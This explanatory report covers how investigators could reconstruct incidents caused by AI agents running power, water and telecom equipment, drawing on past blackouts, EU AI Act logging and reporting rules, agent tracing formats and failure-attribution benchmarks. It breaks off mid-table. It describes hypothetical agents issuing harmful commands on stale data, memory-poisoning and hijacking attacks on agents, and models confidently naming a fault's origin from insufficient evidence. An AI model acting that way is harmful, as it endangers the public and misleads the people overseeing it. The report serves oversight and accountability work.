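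Investigators could fill some of the gaps because other organisations had their own copies. FirstEnergy's system went on collecting valid readings and sending them to its neighbours and to MISO, the regional coordinator. That evening, MISO found out from its log of breaker operations that FirstEnergy's Harding-Chamberlin line had failed at 15:05.

Written logs and company accounts were harder to rely on. One FirstEnergy operator's log had a 14:14 entry about the loss of alarms, but investigators could not tell whether the operator wrote it then or later. FirstEnergy also indicated that it had discovered the loss of the Harding-Chamberlin line while following up a 15:36 call from MISO. Investigators could test this account only because the calls were recorded, and they found nothing in the control room logs or phone transcripts to show that the company knew of the loss before the blackout.

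### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission system operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* summarises their conclusion that several interacting factors, including gaps in voltage control, led to a rapid rise in voltage and a cascade of generators disconnecting in Spain.

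According to ENTSO-E's press briefing *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), the collapse took less than half a minute. At 12:32:57, the grid lost 355 megawatts of generation in Granada. Nineteen seconds later it lost another 727 megawatts in Badajoz, and within another second it lost 928 megawatts across five provinces. By 12:33:21, the alternating-current lines from Spain to France and Morocco had disconnected.

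The panel could not explain some of these losses because fault recordings were missing for some generating units that tripped before the blackout, according to its final report of March 2026, quoted in WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026). The owners all gave this as their reason for not supplying the information. The panel also had difficulty establishing the order of events, because some of the data was not synchronised accurately enough, and it warned that its list might omit some trips. Investigators had made the same complaint about clocks after the 2003 blackout.

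Other data arrived late. The grid operators in Portugal and France supplied theirs on time, but data from third parties in Spain was harder to get, according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring*. The panel was still waiting for some information from Spanish companies when it published its factual report in October 2025, five months after the blackout. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that the panel had significant difficulty getting good data from several distribution companies and generators.

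The panel estimated how much output the grid had lost from the smallest generators, those under one megawatt. The briefing refers to reports of trips among such units from one inverter company.

Paul McArdle of WattClarity questions how complete the panel's diagram of root causes can be with this much data missing. The gaps probably matter less for the overall explanation than for individual plants, because the rise in voltage showed up across the grid. If an AI agent had been running one of the plants that had no fault recording, the panel might have been unable to tell whether the agent or a protection setting had disconnected the plant.

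NERC's standards do not apply in Spain. A rule like PRC-028 would have required recordings at the larger solar and wind plants, but it generally exempts sites below 20 megavolt-amperes, so data on household solar panels would still have been estimated.

### Water

A water utility's control system can archive flows, pressures, tank levels, pump states and chemical doses. Staff also take samples to show the regulator that the water is safe. Under US federal rules, a utility must keep microbiological test results for at least five years and chemical test results for at least ten. Each record includes the date, place and time of the sample and the name of the person who took it.

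These records are good evidence of what was in the water at a given moment, but they can miss a short event. A US utility that treats river or lake water normally has to continuously measure the disinfectant entering its pipes, but one that serves 500 people or fewer may take one sample a day instead. If an agent halved the dose for an hour at night, the morning sample could look normal. Federal drinking water rules have no counterpart to NERC's requirements for clocks and recording rates, so the control-system archive depends largely on what each utility chose to buy and how it configured it.

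Small utilities may also be unable to tell who gave a command. In May 2024 the US Environmental Protection Agency warned that more than 70% of the water systems it had inspected since the previous September were violating basic requirements on risk assessment and emergency planning. Some used a single login for all staff. Even a complete log can't show which employee used a shared login, or whether an AI agent did.

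A disputed incident at Oldsmar, Florida, shows why this can matter. In February 2021 the county sheriff announced that an intruder had taken remote control of a computer at the town's water treatment plant. According to the sheriff, the intruder raised the setting for sodium hydroxide, a caustic chemical, from 100 to 11,100 parts per million, and an operator saw the cursor moving and quickly changed the setting back. The story became a standard example of a cyberattack on a water supply.

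Two years later, Oldsmar's former city manager called the incident a "non-event" and said an employee had probably caused it by accident. The FBI said it could not confirm that a targeted intrusion was responsible. A log of the changed setting is consistent with either an employee's mistake or an intrusion, so investigators would also need a record of whether the change came from a remote session or the plant's own keyboard. Massachusetts officials wrote in a notice to their state's water suppliers that the Oldsmar computers all shared one password for remote access.

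### Telecom

Telecom operators keep detailed records of the frequent changes their engineers make to the settings of routers and mobile sites. A change ticket describes the plan, its risk and who approved it. The equipment can log each command and the account that entered it, and many operators save the configuration from before and after the change. Alarms and traffic measurements then show the effect. Records like these could show which sites an agent such as Deutsche Telekom's RAN Guardian adjusted and what happened to the traffic.

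Rogers, one of Canada's largest operators, had an outage on 8 July 2022 that lasted about 26 hours and affected more than 12 million customers. Canada's telecom regulator, the CRTC, commissioned an inquiry from the consultancy Xona Partners and published a summary in 2024. During the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade to Rogers' core network, staff removed a filter from some routers, and a flood of routing information overwhelmed the routers at the centre of the network.

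Rogers first rated the upgrade as high risk, but an algorithm lowered the rating to low after the earlier phases went well. Xona found that this departed from industry practice, which calls for close scrutiny and laboratory tests before such a change. A ticket that recorded only the final rating would have made the change look routine. The useful evidence was how the algorithm arrived at the rating, and the same will be true for an agent that assesses its own proposed changes.

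The routers also kept error logs, but staff couldn't get to them because the management network they used to reach the routers relied on the failed core. Engineers took about 14 hours to identify the cause. An agent's records should be accessible by a route that still works when the network the agent controls fails.

After an outage, regulators usually receive a report rather than the logs. In 2023 the CRTC began requiring Canadian telecom operators to notify it of a major outage within two hours and to file a full report within 14 days. The report gives the company's own explanation, which can be no better than the records its engineers had.

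### What is missing when an agent gives the command

Suppose the utility with breaker CB-14 had all the power-sector records described above. The sequence-of-events recorder would show that the breaker opened just after 14:07:12. The SCADA archive would show an open command from the account agent-02 and a voltage at node 7 that had already recovered to 0.99. The security log would show a valid login by agent-02, perhaps from several days earlier, when the software last started. An investigator could prove that the account sent the command and that the breaker opened, but the command would look inexplicable because the voltage was normal.

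The archive also holds the old reading of 0.94 from 13:52, but it does not show that the agent had this value in its context. These records also do not identify the version of the agent. The account name stays the same when a supplier replaces the model or an engineer edits the instructions, so agent-02 may behave differently from one day to the next.

The records also lack the reason for the command. Investigators can ask human operators for their reasons. In 2003 they interviewed control room staff about what each person saw, knew and did at key moments, and why, and they had phone transcripts to compare with the answers. Recorded phone lines don't capture the data an agent exchanges with other programs. Investigators could ask the model about the command afterwards, but it would write a new answer, and it would lack the information the agent had acted on unless someone had stored the context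 from 14:07.

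## What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically. When an agent gives a command, these logs could provide some of the evidence missing from equipment records, such as the data the agent had read and the version that was running. The Act divides the duties between the system's provider and its deployer. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses it. A utility that buys an agent is a deployer, and one that builds an agent for its own control room is normally both.

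These duties will apply to utility systems from 2 December 2027. Many agents may still not be subject to them, because in utilities the Act treats only "safety components" as high-risk.

### Making and keeping logs

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that they can automatically record events throughout their lifetime. The European Commission's *Article 12* lists three purposes for these records. They must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, meaning an unplanned change that affects its compliance or its intended purpose. They must also help the provider monitor the system once it is on the market and help the deployer monitor it in operation.

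Accident investigation is not one of the three listed purposes, and they only partly cover it. For example, a monthly count of rejected commands would help a provider notice that an agent was performing worse, but it would not explain why the agent opened a particular circuit breaker.

Providers (Article 19) and deployers (Article 26(6)) must also keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose. This period must be at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise.

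The limit to logs "under their control" matters when a software supplier sells the agent and a third company runs the underlying model. That third company is neither provider nor deployer of the agent, so neither article requires it to keep logs. Article 25(4), as amended by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), instead requires the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. A provider could use that agreement to require the model's developer to store inputs and outputs, but Article 25(4) does not mention logs.

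Under Article 25, a utility can also become a provider unintentionally if it gives a general-purpose agent a high-risk task. The original supplier must then cooperate and share technical documentation, unless it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. In that case, the utility would be responsible for logging a system whose inner workings it might not be able to see.

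Article 26(5) requires the utility, as deployer, to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If the utility has reason to think that following those instructions creates a risk, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use, which assumes that the control room can still run without the agent. If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

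### Reporting a serious incident

Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, in the country where the incident happened. According to Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024), the provider must report as soon as it has established that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The provider has at most 15 days to report, counted from when it learns of the incident or, in some cases, from when the deployer does.

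The reporting limit is ten days for a death and two days for some disruptions of critical infrastructure. To fall in the two-day category, a disruption must be "serious and irreversible", according to the legal definition quoted in the European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on incidents. This is much narrower than "critical infrastructure hit", which is how the training company AI CERTs summarises the category. Engineers restored the power after the Iberian blackout and the phone service after the Rogers outage, so on an ordinary reading of "irreversible", even outages on that scale might miss the two-day category. They would then count as serious incidents only if they also caused, for example, a death or serious damage to property.

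Under Article 73, providers that already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU law have to report only breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights. A power company that built its own agent might therefore report an outage only under EU cybersecurity or resilience rules, which were not written to cover details such as the agent's context or model version.

The provider may send an incomplete first report to meet the deadline. It must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

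This last rule is valuable for agents because an engineer can destroy evidence by editing an agent's instructions or clearing its memory. However, the provider only has to inform the authorities, not get their permission. The rule also concerns changes the provider makes while investigating, so it may not stop a model developer's scheduled update or a utility's operator from restarting the agent to restore power.

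### The delay to December 2027

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Its preamble cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons for the change. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which include those in critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

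Agents that utilities install before the deadline may be exempt from the Act. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) explains that the Act will not cover high-risk systems already in use by then unless their design changes significantly. Systems that public authorities use must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, which could include some municipal water services. For other agents, coverage depends largely on what counts as a significant change. A supplier may replace the underlying model several times a year while the screens and tools stay the same. If a new model counts as a significant change, most older agents will soon come under the Act. Otherwise, an agent installed in 2027 could run for years with no logging duty.

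The reporting and logging requirements may also start on different dates. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), a paper on security incidents with AI agents, gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the reporting requirement in Article 73 applies. A provider might therefore have to report an incident in early 2027, before Article 12 requires the system to record anything that could explain it.

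### Which utility agents are high-risk

Point 2 of Annex III lists AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes safety components narrowly, as systems that directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, or people's health and safety and property, but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function. It excludes systems that serve only cybersecurity. Its examples are water-pressure monitoring and fire alarm controls in cloud computing centres.

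Under this definition, the more a network depends on an agent for its normal running, the weaker the case for calling the agent a safety component. A pressure sensor counts as one, but an agent that decides how much each power station generates may not, because it is part of how the grid works.

The latest official guidance is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. The final version was due by the end of 2026, according to the compliance software company Secure Privacy (2026). It will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation.

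The draft treats a system as high-risk only if it performs a safety function in one of the listed sectors and its user is a "critical entity", an organisation that a member state has designated under the EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive. The same dosing agent could therefore be high-risk at a large city's water company but unregulated at a small town's.

The safety functions are detecting dangerous situations, detecting the need for critical maintenance, preventing harm, limiting it, mitigating its consequences, and supervising another system that does one of these things. The system must directly protect against physical harm to people or physical damage to property. Optimisation, information and support do not count as safety functions. Protecting against loss of service alone apparently does not count either. The draft excludes a road-traffic tool partly because it affects the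 availability of services without being "inherently responsible for triggering harmful outcomes".

#### Dispatching power

Dispatch means deciding which generators run and at what output. An agent that forecasts demand or recommends a schedule would not be covered, since the European Commission excludes both forecasting and recommendation tools. The Commission also excludes a system that forecasts grid imbalances. It accepts that a malfunction could affect grid stability and interrupt supply, but excludes the system because it finds no direct link to that harm.

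None of the electricity examples has an AI system switching equipment by itself, so an agent that carries out its own schedule is harder to classify. If its purpose is to cut costs, the exclusion for optimisation suggests that it also falls outside the category. The agent with authority over CB-14 is more likely to fall inside, because it cuts off some customers to protect the rest of the network. It performs one of the listed functions if the provider describes its purpose as preventing damage to equipment, but probably not if the provider describes it as keeping voltages efficient. Under the draft, companies should also consider whether another system would prevent the damage anyway. Power lines usually have protective relays, which could change the answer.

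Two of the draft's examples are difficult to reconcile. The draft covers a system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution, stability or shutdowns, but excludes one that detects them for a human operator to check, because that system only "exists to enrich the decision-making process". A control-room assistant could fit either description.

The draft is also inconsistent about how to classify a system that the infrastructure could run without. For a tool that recognises heavy vehicles on weak bridges, which the draft compares to an emergency button, this counts in favour of high-risk status, but for a traffic-optimisation tool it counts against.

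#### Dosing water

The draft's water examples do not include chemical dosing. They are a pressure sensor and a tool that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water, both of which warn of danger without controlling anything. A dosing agent acts directly on what people drink, but it protects customers' health and does little to protect the pipes. Because the draft's infrastructure chapter concentrates on the integrity of the infrastructure, a provider could argue that dosing falls outside its scope.

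That argument looks weak against the Act itself. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* explains that a system can be a safety component either because of its purpose or because its failure would endanger health, safety or property. The European Union wrote the second ground into a new Article 6(1b) in July, two months after the draft guidelines appeared. The paragraph before it excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of matters such as optimisation, efficiency and automation, but Article 6(1b) overrides that exclusion for any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. An agent that could add a dangerous amount of sodium hydroxide to a town's water, as in the disputed case at Oldsmar, meets that test.

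Article 6(1b) also reopens the question of whether dispatch agents are high-risk. A long blackout endangers people who rely on medical equipment at home, so a court could find that a dispatch agent's failure endangers health. But according to the preamble to the July changes, the legislators wanted to narrow the high-risk category, and including every system that could cause an outage would widen it. It would help if the final guidelines settled this.

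#### Rerouting telecom traffic

An agent that moves data traffic between routers or mobile sites is probably not high-risk under the Act. For digital infrastructure, the European Commission's draft guidelines exclude systems that optimise the network, adapt it to customers' needs or predict its load. That description fits Deutsche Telekom's RAN Guardian. By contrast, the draft includes systems that adjust traffic lights, because a mistake can cause a crash. A telecom mistake can also lead to deaths if it prevents people from calling an ambulance, but the draft gives no such example.

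The agents best documented as acting alone are among the least likely to come under the Act's logging rules, which is awkward for investigators.

#### The exemption in Article 6(3)

A system that meets all these conditions can still be exempt under Article 6(3) if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of a completed human activity, detects deviations from earlier decisions, or prepares for a human assessment. The provider decides whether the exemption applies, but it must document its reasons before the system goes on the market and register the system in an EU database. The authorities can ask for this documentation.

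An agent that only finds the right page of a switching manual might be exempt as preparatory, but one that recommends opening CB-14 would not be, because under the draft a specific recommendation plays a decisive role in the decision. A provider also cannot avoid high-risk classification by splitting an agent into harmless parts, because the European Commission treats linked components, including agents that coordinate with one another, as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose. McCann FitzGerald expects the exemption to matter little in infrastructure, since directly protecting a plant is not a minor task.

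Adding a human approver does not change the classification either, according to the draft's general chapter. Yet the electricity examples lean heavily on the human operator. One excluded system predicts outages and warns the control room, and the draft gives as one reason that it does not act by itself. A supplier of advisory agents could rely on that example and keep no logs under the Act, even if operators accepted nearly every warning. (How to record what the operators approved is a separate problem.)

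### What a log has to contain

Article 12 leaves the content of a high-risk agent's log almost entirely open. It sets minimum fields for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by their faces. Those logs must show when each use started and ended, which reference database the system searched, which input data led to a match, and who verified the result.

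The four fields suit a system that makes one comparison at a time. They could let a person who was wrongly stopped find out which image produced the match and who checked it. The Act has no such list for utilities and requires only that traceability be "appropriate to the intended purpose".

Two providers could read that phrase differently. One might log each run's start time, end time and error codes, while another might store the model version and the complete context for every output. Only the second log would contain the out-of-date reading behind the CB-14 command. An authority might eventually find the first log inadequate, but probably only after an incident exposed the problem.

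### The two logging standards

Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standards project, covers logging for AI systems in general. Its draft scope includes common logging capabilities, requirements and an information model, which is a shared structure for log entries. The European draft prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight, and is meant to support the Act's requirements on these subjects.

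If a provider follows a harmonised standard, which is a European standard that the EU has accepted and listed in its Official Journal, authorities presume that the provider's system complies with the requirements the standard covers. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard, so following it would not give a provider this presumption unless the EU adopted it in the same way.

Neither was available as a harmonised standard by late October 2026. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated on 21 October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One standard, on quality management, had come out in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. Providers therefore had no finished logging standard to design for, with about a year left before the duties apply.

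A logging standard must specify which events to log, what triggers an entry and which fields each entry contains. For an agent, an event could be a whole run, a single output or each tool call. This choice and the choice of trigger both affect how much an investigator can reconstruct. For example, a system that saved its context only when a check failed would have saved nothing about CB-14, because the command was valid and the agent had permission to send it. Continuous recording, as on grid disturbance recorders, avoids this problem.

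Article 12 also applies to software that screens job applicants or marks exams, so a general standard is unlikely to require details specific to utilities, such as the age of a voltage reading or the position of a valve. Even with a good general standard, utilities will still need to work out which of these details to record.

### Reporting the whole trajectory

Pustozerova and colleagues argue that an incident report on an agent should describe its whole trajectory, meaning the sequence of steps that led to the harm, and the context at each step. Their paper, which draws on 23 experts from universities and companies, deals with attacks on agents, but they think their description of the agent could also be used for incidents that the AI itself causes.

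They want companies to store an agent's full context in tamper-proof form because an agent's errors can be harder to explain than those of an ordinary AI system. A single input and its output may be enough to explain an ordinary system's error, but an agent's error can develop over many steps of reasoning, tool use and memory access, even when each component works as intended. The conditions that led to the incident may never have occurred in testing, and some of the evidence, such as manipulated context, may exist only while the agent is running.

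Their proposed scheme has about 18 elements. The table lists some of them, with the question each could help answer at a utility.

| Element | What the report includes | Question for a utility |
|---|---|---|
| Data provenance | Source and version of external data, or the data itself | Was the voltage reading current? |
| Reads and writes | All data the agent read and every change it wrote | Did an old note in the agent's memory mislead it? |
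| Autonomy | What the design allowed and what the agent did in practice | Did the agent act alone where staff expected to be asked? |
| Tools | Tools available, and each call with its arguments and response | Did the agent choose the wrong tool, or did the tool give a wrong answer? |
| Delegation and identity | The person or agent that started the task, and the permissions in use | On whose authority did the command go out? |
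| Communication | All messages between agents | Which agent introduced the error? |

The framework by Ezell and colleagues already covers much of this, including tool calls and the data they return. The additions are mainly records of memory, delegation and messages between agents, which matter most where several agents share a task, as in Deutsche Telekom's MINDR.

Pustozerova and colleagues find the Act's logging articles inadequate for this purpose. Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) provide for logging a system's history, but they prescribe no fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation. The six-month minimum retention period could also be too short. An attacker might plant false information in an agent's memory gradually, and the utility could lawfully delete the log of the first entries before anyone noticed.

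Article 73 applies only when harm occurs. If an intruder took control of an AI agent that controls dosing and the utility discovered this before the dose changed, Article 73 would not require a report. Aviation investigators study near misses, but the Act has no equivalent process for AI agents.

The proposal is a synthesis of expert opinion that nobody has yet tested in a real investigation. The paper leaves open which elements should be compulsory and how much time before and after an incident the records should cover. Some elements also carry risks. For example, the scheme includes the authentication tokens the agent used, and a log full of working credentials would be an attractive target. An investigator would usually need only an identifier for each token.

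### A flexible rule or a fixed list

The main argument for leaving Article 12 flexible is that the Act covers so many uses that no single list of log fields could suit them all, from exam marking and credit scoring to power grids. A list can also become outdated. The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, and fields drafted then might well have described systems that classify an image or score an application, and omitted tool calls and messages between agents. Without a fixed list, providers can update their logs and standards bodies can update their standards without waiting for new legislation.

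Flexibility also lets a company limit what it collects. Full traces take up storage and may contain personal data, which companies must minimise under EU privacy law. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that reports can leak trade secrets and that an attacker might cause an incident solely to force a company to disclose confidential information. They also warn that paperwork could itself cause failures. But some of these objections concern disclosure more than logging, and separating retained records from reported ones, as Ezell and colleagues suggest, would help to address them.

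The argument against the flexible rule is that providers decide which events are relevant before anyone knows what will go wrong. Providers also have reasons to keep the list short, since logs cost money and may later provide evidence that their product was at fault. If each provider chooses differently, investigators will have trouble comparing two incidents or following a command from one company's agent to another's. The delay to the standards makes these problems worse because the rule depends on them for detail.

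For biometric systems, a sensitive use, the legislators added a short list of compulsory fields to the general rule. The same approach would suit agents that can operate breakers, valves or dosing pumps. Legislators could write such a list without predicting how models will develop, because investigators will need the version, the context, the command and the result whatever the technology. On the evidence so far, the flexible rule is reasonable for the Act as a whole but too weak for these agents.

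Utilities can set requirements through their purchasing contracts without waiting for an amendment. The European Commission notes that operators can demand high-risk compliance in these contracts whether or not a government has designated them as critical, and without revealing that status to the supplier. For an agent, the contract would also have to name the fields to be logged, because a supplier could promise full compliance with Article 12 and still deliver a log of start times and error codes.

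## Recording what the agent saw, did and was allowed to do

Most of the fields such a contract should name belong to the agent trace. In the breaker example, only the trace connects the voltage reading from 13:52 with the command that opened CB-14 at 14:07. Software developers already collect traces to debug their agents, and researchers have tested how often a trace can be used to find the step where a run went wrong.

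### How a trace is built

The scaffolding gives each run an identifier and attaches it to every step, which developers call a span. Each span also has its own identifier, a start and end time, and a link to its parent, the larger step it belongs to. The top span covers the whole run, with model calls and tool calls beneath it. If the agent hands part of the task to another agent, that agent's steps go beneath the step that called it. Without these links, when several agents worked at once, an investigator could see the order of events but not which agent had requested what.

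A full record of a model call contains the context, the output, the exact model version and settings such as the random seed. A full record of a tool call contains the tool's name, the arguments, the result and any error. The supplier may not have to rewrite the agent to provide these records. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) placed a small program between existing agents and their models. The program copied every request, response and tool interaction without changes to the agents' code.

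OpenTelemetry, an open project that sets common formats for monitoring software, has standard names for many of these fields. The table shows the step of run 88 in which the agent opens CB-14. The values are invented and the identifiers shortened. The names that begin with "gen_ai" come from the project's attribute list, *Gen AI*.

| Field | Value | Recorded by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Trace identifier | run-88 | Yes |
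| Span identifier | step-08 | Yes |
| Parent span | step-01 (the whole run) | Yes |
| Start and end time | 14:07:12.310 to 14:07:12.790 | Yes |
| gen_ai.operation.name | execute_tool | Yes |
| gen_ai.tool.name | open_breaker | Yes |
| gen_ai.tool.call.id | call-3f9a | Yes, if available |
| gen_ai.tool.call.arguments | breaker: CB-14 | No |
| gen_ai.tool.call.result | accepted | No |
| error.type | none | Only after an error |
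| utility.command.id | cmd-20419 | No, the utility has to add it |

The call identifier also appears in the model's output and in its next input, so an investigator can trace a command from the text that requested it to its result.

With the default settings, this record would show that the agent used its breaker-opening tool at 14:07:12, but not which breaker it opened. For a model call, the defaults record the model's name, the amount of text that went in and out, and the reason the model stopped. They leave out the instructions, the messages, the output, the list of available tools and any documents the agent retrieved. An investigator would know how much text the model received, but not that the text included an old voltage.

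OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* says that this content is often large and sensitive, and that storing it can be expensive or conflict with regulations. Developers can omit it, include it in the trace, or store it elsewhere and put a reference in the trace. The project recommends separate storage for live systems with large volumes or sensitive data. That suits a utility, which could let engineers see routine timings without giving them access to network details. But the document still lists a common way to record the references as unfinished work, so each supplier may do it differently. It also allows software to shorten long messages, which could remove the time of a measurement.

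The agent's version field and the trace sampling rate also need attention. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* includes a field for the agent's version, but it stays empty unless the application supplies a value. Many monitoring systems save space by keeping only a sample of traces. A sample is enough to measure average speed, but it could omit the run that opened CB-14, so an agent that can operate equipment needs a trace of every run.

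The conventions may also change. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, still classed them as in development, and had not officially released them by 21 August. A contract that required only "OpenTelemetry-compatible" logs would therefore guarantee very little.

### Linking a command to the equipment

The agent's trace and the plant's records need a shared identifier. The scaffolding can create one for each command (cmd-20419 in the example), write it in the trace and send it to SCADA with the command. If SCADA writes the same identifier in its event log, an investigator can trace a breaker operation to the agent run that commanded it, or the reverse.

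SCADA may be unable to pass the identifier to the controller at the site, because Modbus, an old protocol that many plants still use, carries little more than an address and a value. Investigators then have to match the command to the breaker's response by equipment and time. The SCADA log shows cmd-20419 going to CB-14 at 14:07:12.481, and the sequence-of-events recorder shows the breaker opening a fraction of a second later. This works if the clocks agree and nobody else sent a command to the same breaker. If an operator had also pressed "open" in that second, the SCADA log would show both commands, but investigators might not be able to tell which one opened the breaker.

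A missing identifier can help clear an agent. If circuit breaker CB-14 opened and the SCADA log contained no command at all, a protective relay or a person at the substation would more likely have opened it.

Readings need the same treatment as commands. If each value that reaches the agent is recorded with its SCADA tag and time of measurement, an investigator can look it up in the archive and see that a newer reading of 0.99 was available. The trace should also record SCADA's acceptance of a command separately from confirmation that the equipment moved. In the table, "accepted" means only that SCADA took the command, and the result would have been the same if the breaker had jammed.

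### How often a trace leads to the cause

Failure attribution is the task of identifying, from the trace of a failed run, the agent and step responsible. In most studies a language model reads the trace, so the scores depend on the model as well as the trace.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, assembled an early test called Who&When. It contains 184 failures by 127 multi-agent systems on questions that required steps such as searching the web or reading files. Three experts labelled the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, meaning the earliest step at which a correction would have led to success. The labelling took them about 84 hours in total, nearly half an hour per failure, and each expert was unsure of 15% to 30% of the labels. At best, language models matched the experts' agreed answers 53.5% of the time for the agent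 and 14.2% for the step. On the longer runs, which came from a hand-designed system, no method found the right step more than 8.8% of the time.

The problem was partly that the Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote but not its full input. Chen and colleagues judge that in at least 21% of the cases, a developer could not reliably find the cause from such logs.

Chen and colleagues' own test, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs from three systems, with the complete input to every step. Two of the systems answered questions like those in Who&When, and the third repaired software. The experts who labelled the runs agreed fairly well before discussing them. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, they scored 0.72 on which agent caused the failure and 0.64 on which step did. Chen and colleagues then removed parts of the trace and measured how often an automated analyser still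 found the cause.

| What the analyser had | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| No task description, configuration or system design | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither of these | 54% | 17% |

This is good evidence for storing the context, because the runs and the analyser were the same each time and only the record changed. Missing inputs lowered the analyser's score for finding the faulty step more than its score for finding the responsible agent. An investigator can often guess from an agent's role that it was responsible, but needs to know what the agent had read to see where it went wrong. Letting the analyser rerun parts of the episode raised its score for finding the step to 33%.

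In those tests, the analyser also had the correct answer to the original task. Without that answer, the scores on full traces fell to 59% for identifying the agent and 26% for identifying the step. After an outage, investigators know the result was bad but may still disagree about what the agent should have done.

The two tests also define the decisive step differently. Who&When defines it as the earliest error that mattered. TraceElephant instead selects a later check if that check was meant to catch the error but didn't. Suppose a utility's program for rejecting old readings let the 13:52 value through. The decisive step would be fetching the value under Who&When's rule and the failed check under TraceElephant's. A utility would want to fix both, so an incident report should not stop at a single step.

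#### Telling the origin from the symptom

A log can show that a run failed without showing where the failure began. Zhu and Pu (2026), in *TelemetrySuffBench*, tested this with 312 artificial traces, 216 of which had a planted fault. In each faulty run, one of nine components picked a wrong or outdated reference early, but nothing looked wrong until a later step used that reference and changed the wrong record. The CB-14 case follows the same pattern, since the later steps worked correctly but used a reading that was already out of date.

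Five language models read several versions of each trace. With the full trace, they found the step where the fault began in 33.8% (Qwen 3.7 Max) to 97.2% (GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5) of the faulty runs. When Zhu and Pu kept only the fields that map directly onto generic OpenTelemetry fields, the models still detected almost every failure but found its origin at most 0.5% of the time. In 99% of cases, they identified the later symptom as the origin.

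Zhu and Pu then removed one kind of information at a time. When they hid which reference each component had chosen, none of the models found the origin in any run. When they hid the data connecting each reference to an actual record, accuracy fell to between 9% and 66%. The models also never found the origin from a trace with only tool activity, final checks and error status. This is an argument for utilities to record which reading the agent used and where it came from, as well as the command and its effect.

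The zero is partly a result of the design, because the researchers built the faulty runs in pairs that become identical once the choice of reference is hidden, so no reader could reliably tell them apart. The OpenTelemetry version was also narrow, and a utility that switched on the optional content would probably keep more of the evidence. However, the pattern was similar on 218 natural failures from TraceElephant, where the same models found the decisive step in 9.6% to 24.3% of runs with the content and in none without it.

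The study also gave models traces that were identical despite having different origins, so the only correct answer was that the evidence was insufficient. On the more detailed of these traces, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max named a single origin every time. GPT-5.5 did so in 87.5% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.4% and Claude Opus 5 in 12.5%. Telling the models to rule out the alternatives first lowered the rate to zero for Claude Opus 5 and to 38.9% for GPT-5.5, but made no difference for DeepSeek-V4-Pro or Qwen 3.7 Max. A model that reads a utility's incident logs may therefore name a single origin even when the records are too incomplete to establish one.

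#### Where accuracy stands

Scores have risen considerably since 2025. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes DuoTrace, a filter that learns what the steps of successful runs look like. It selects the most unusual 20% of steps in a failed run and passes them, with the steps around them, to a language model. On the 184 Who&When failures, the filter improved all six methods tested with it, raising accuracy by an average of 11.2 percentage points for identifying the agent and 7.7 for identifying the step. The best combination identified the right agent in 72.3% of cases and the right step in 50.0%.

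Two studies from October 2026 used the same failures. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, simply asked recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, to name the step that caused each failure. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, built a method called SOAP because later steps often look worse than the original mistake. In one Who&When run, for example, a wrong click at step 12 took the browser to an irrelevant page, and the agents then made several failed attempts to recover. SOAP scores how suspicious each step looks and passes part of that score back to the earlier steps that step relied on.

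The table compares the best results for finding the right step. The short runs average 9 steps and the long ones 29.

| Study and method | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|
| DuoTrace with an existing method | 58.7% | 31.0% |
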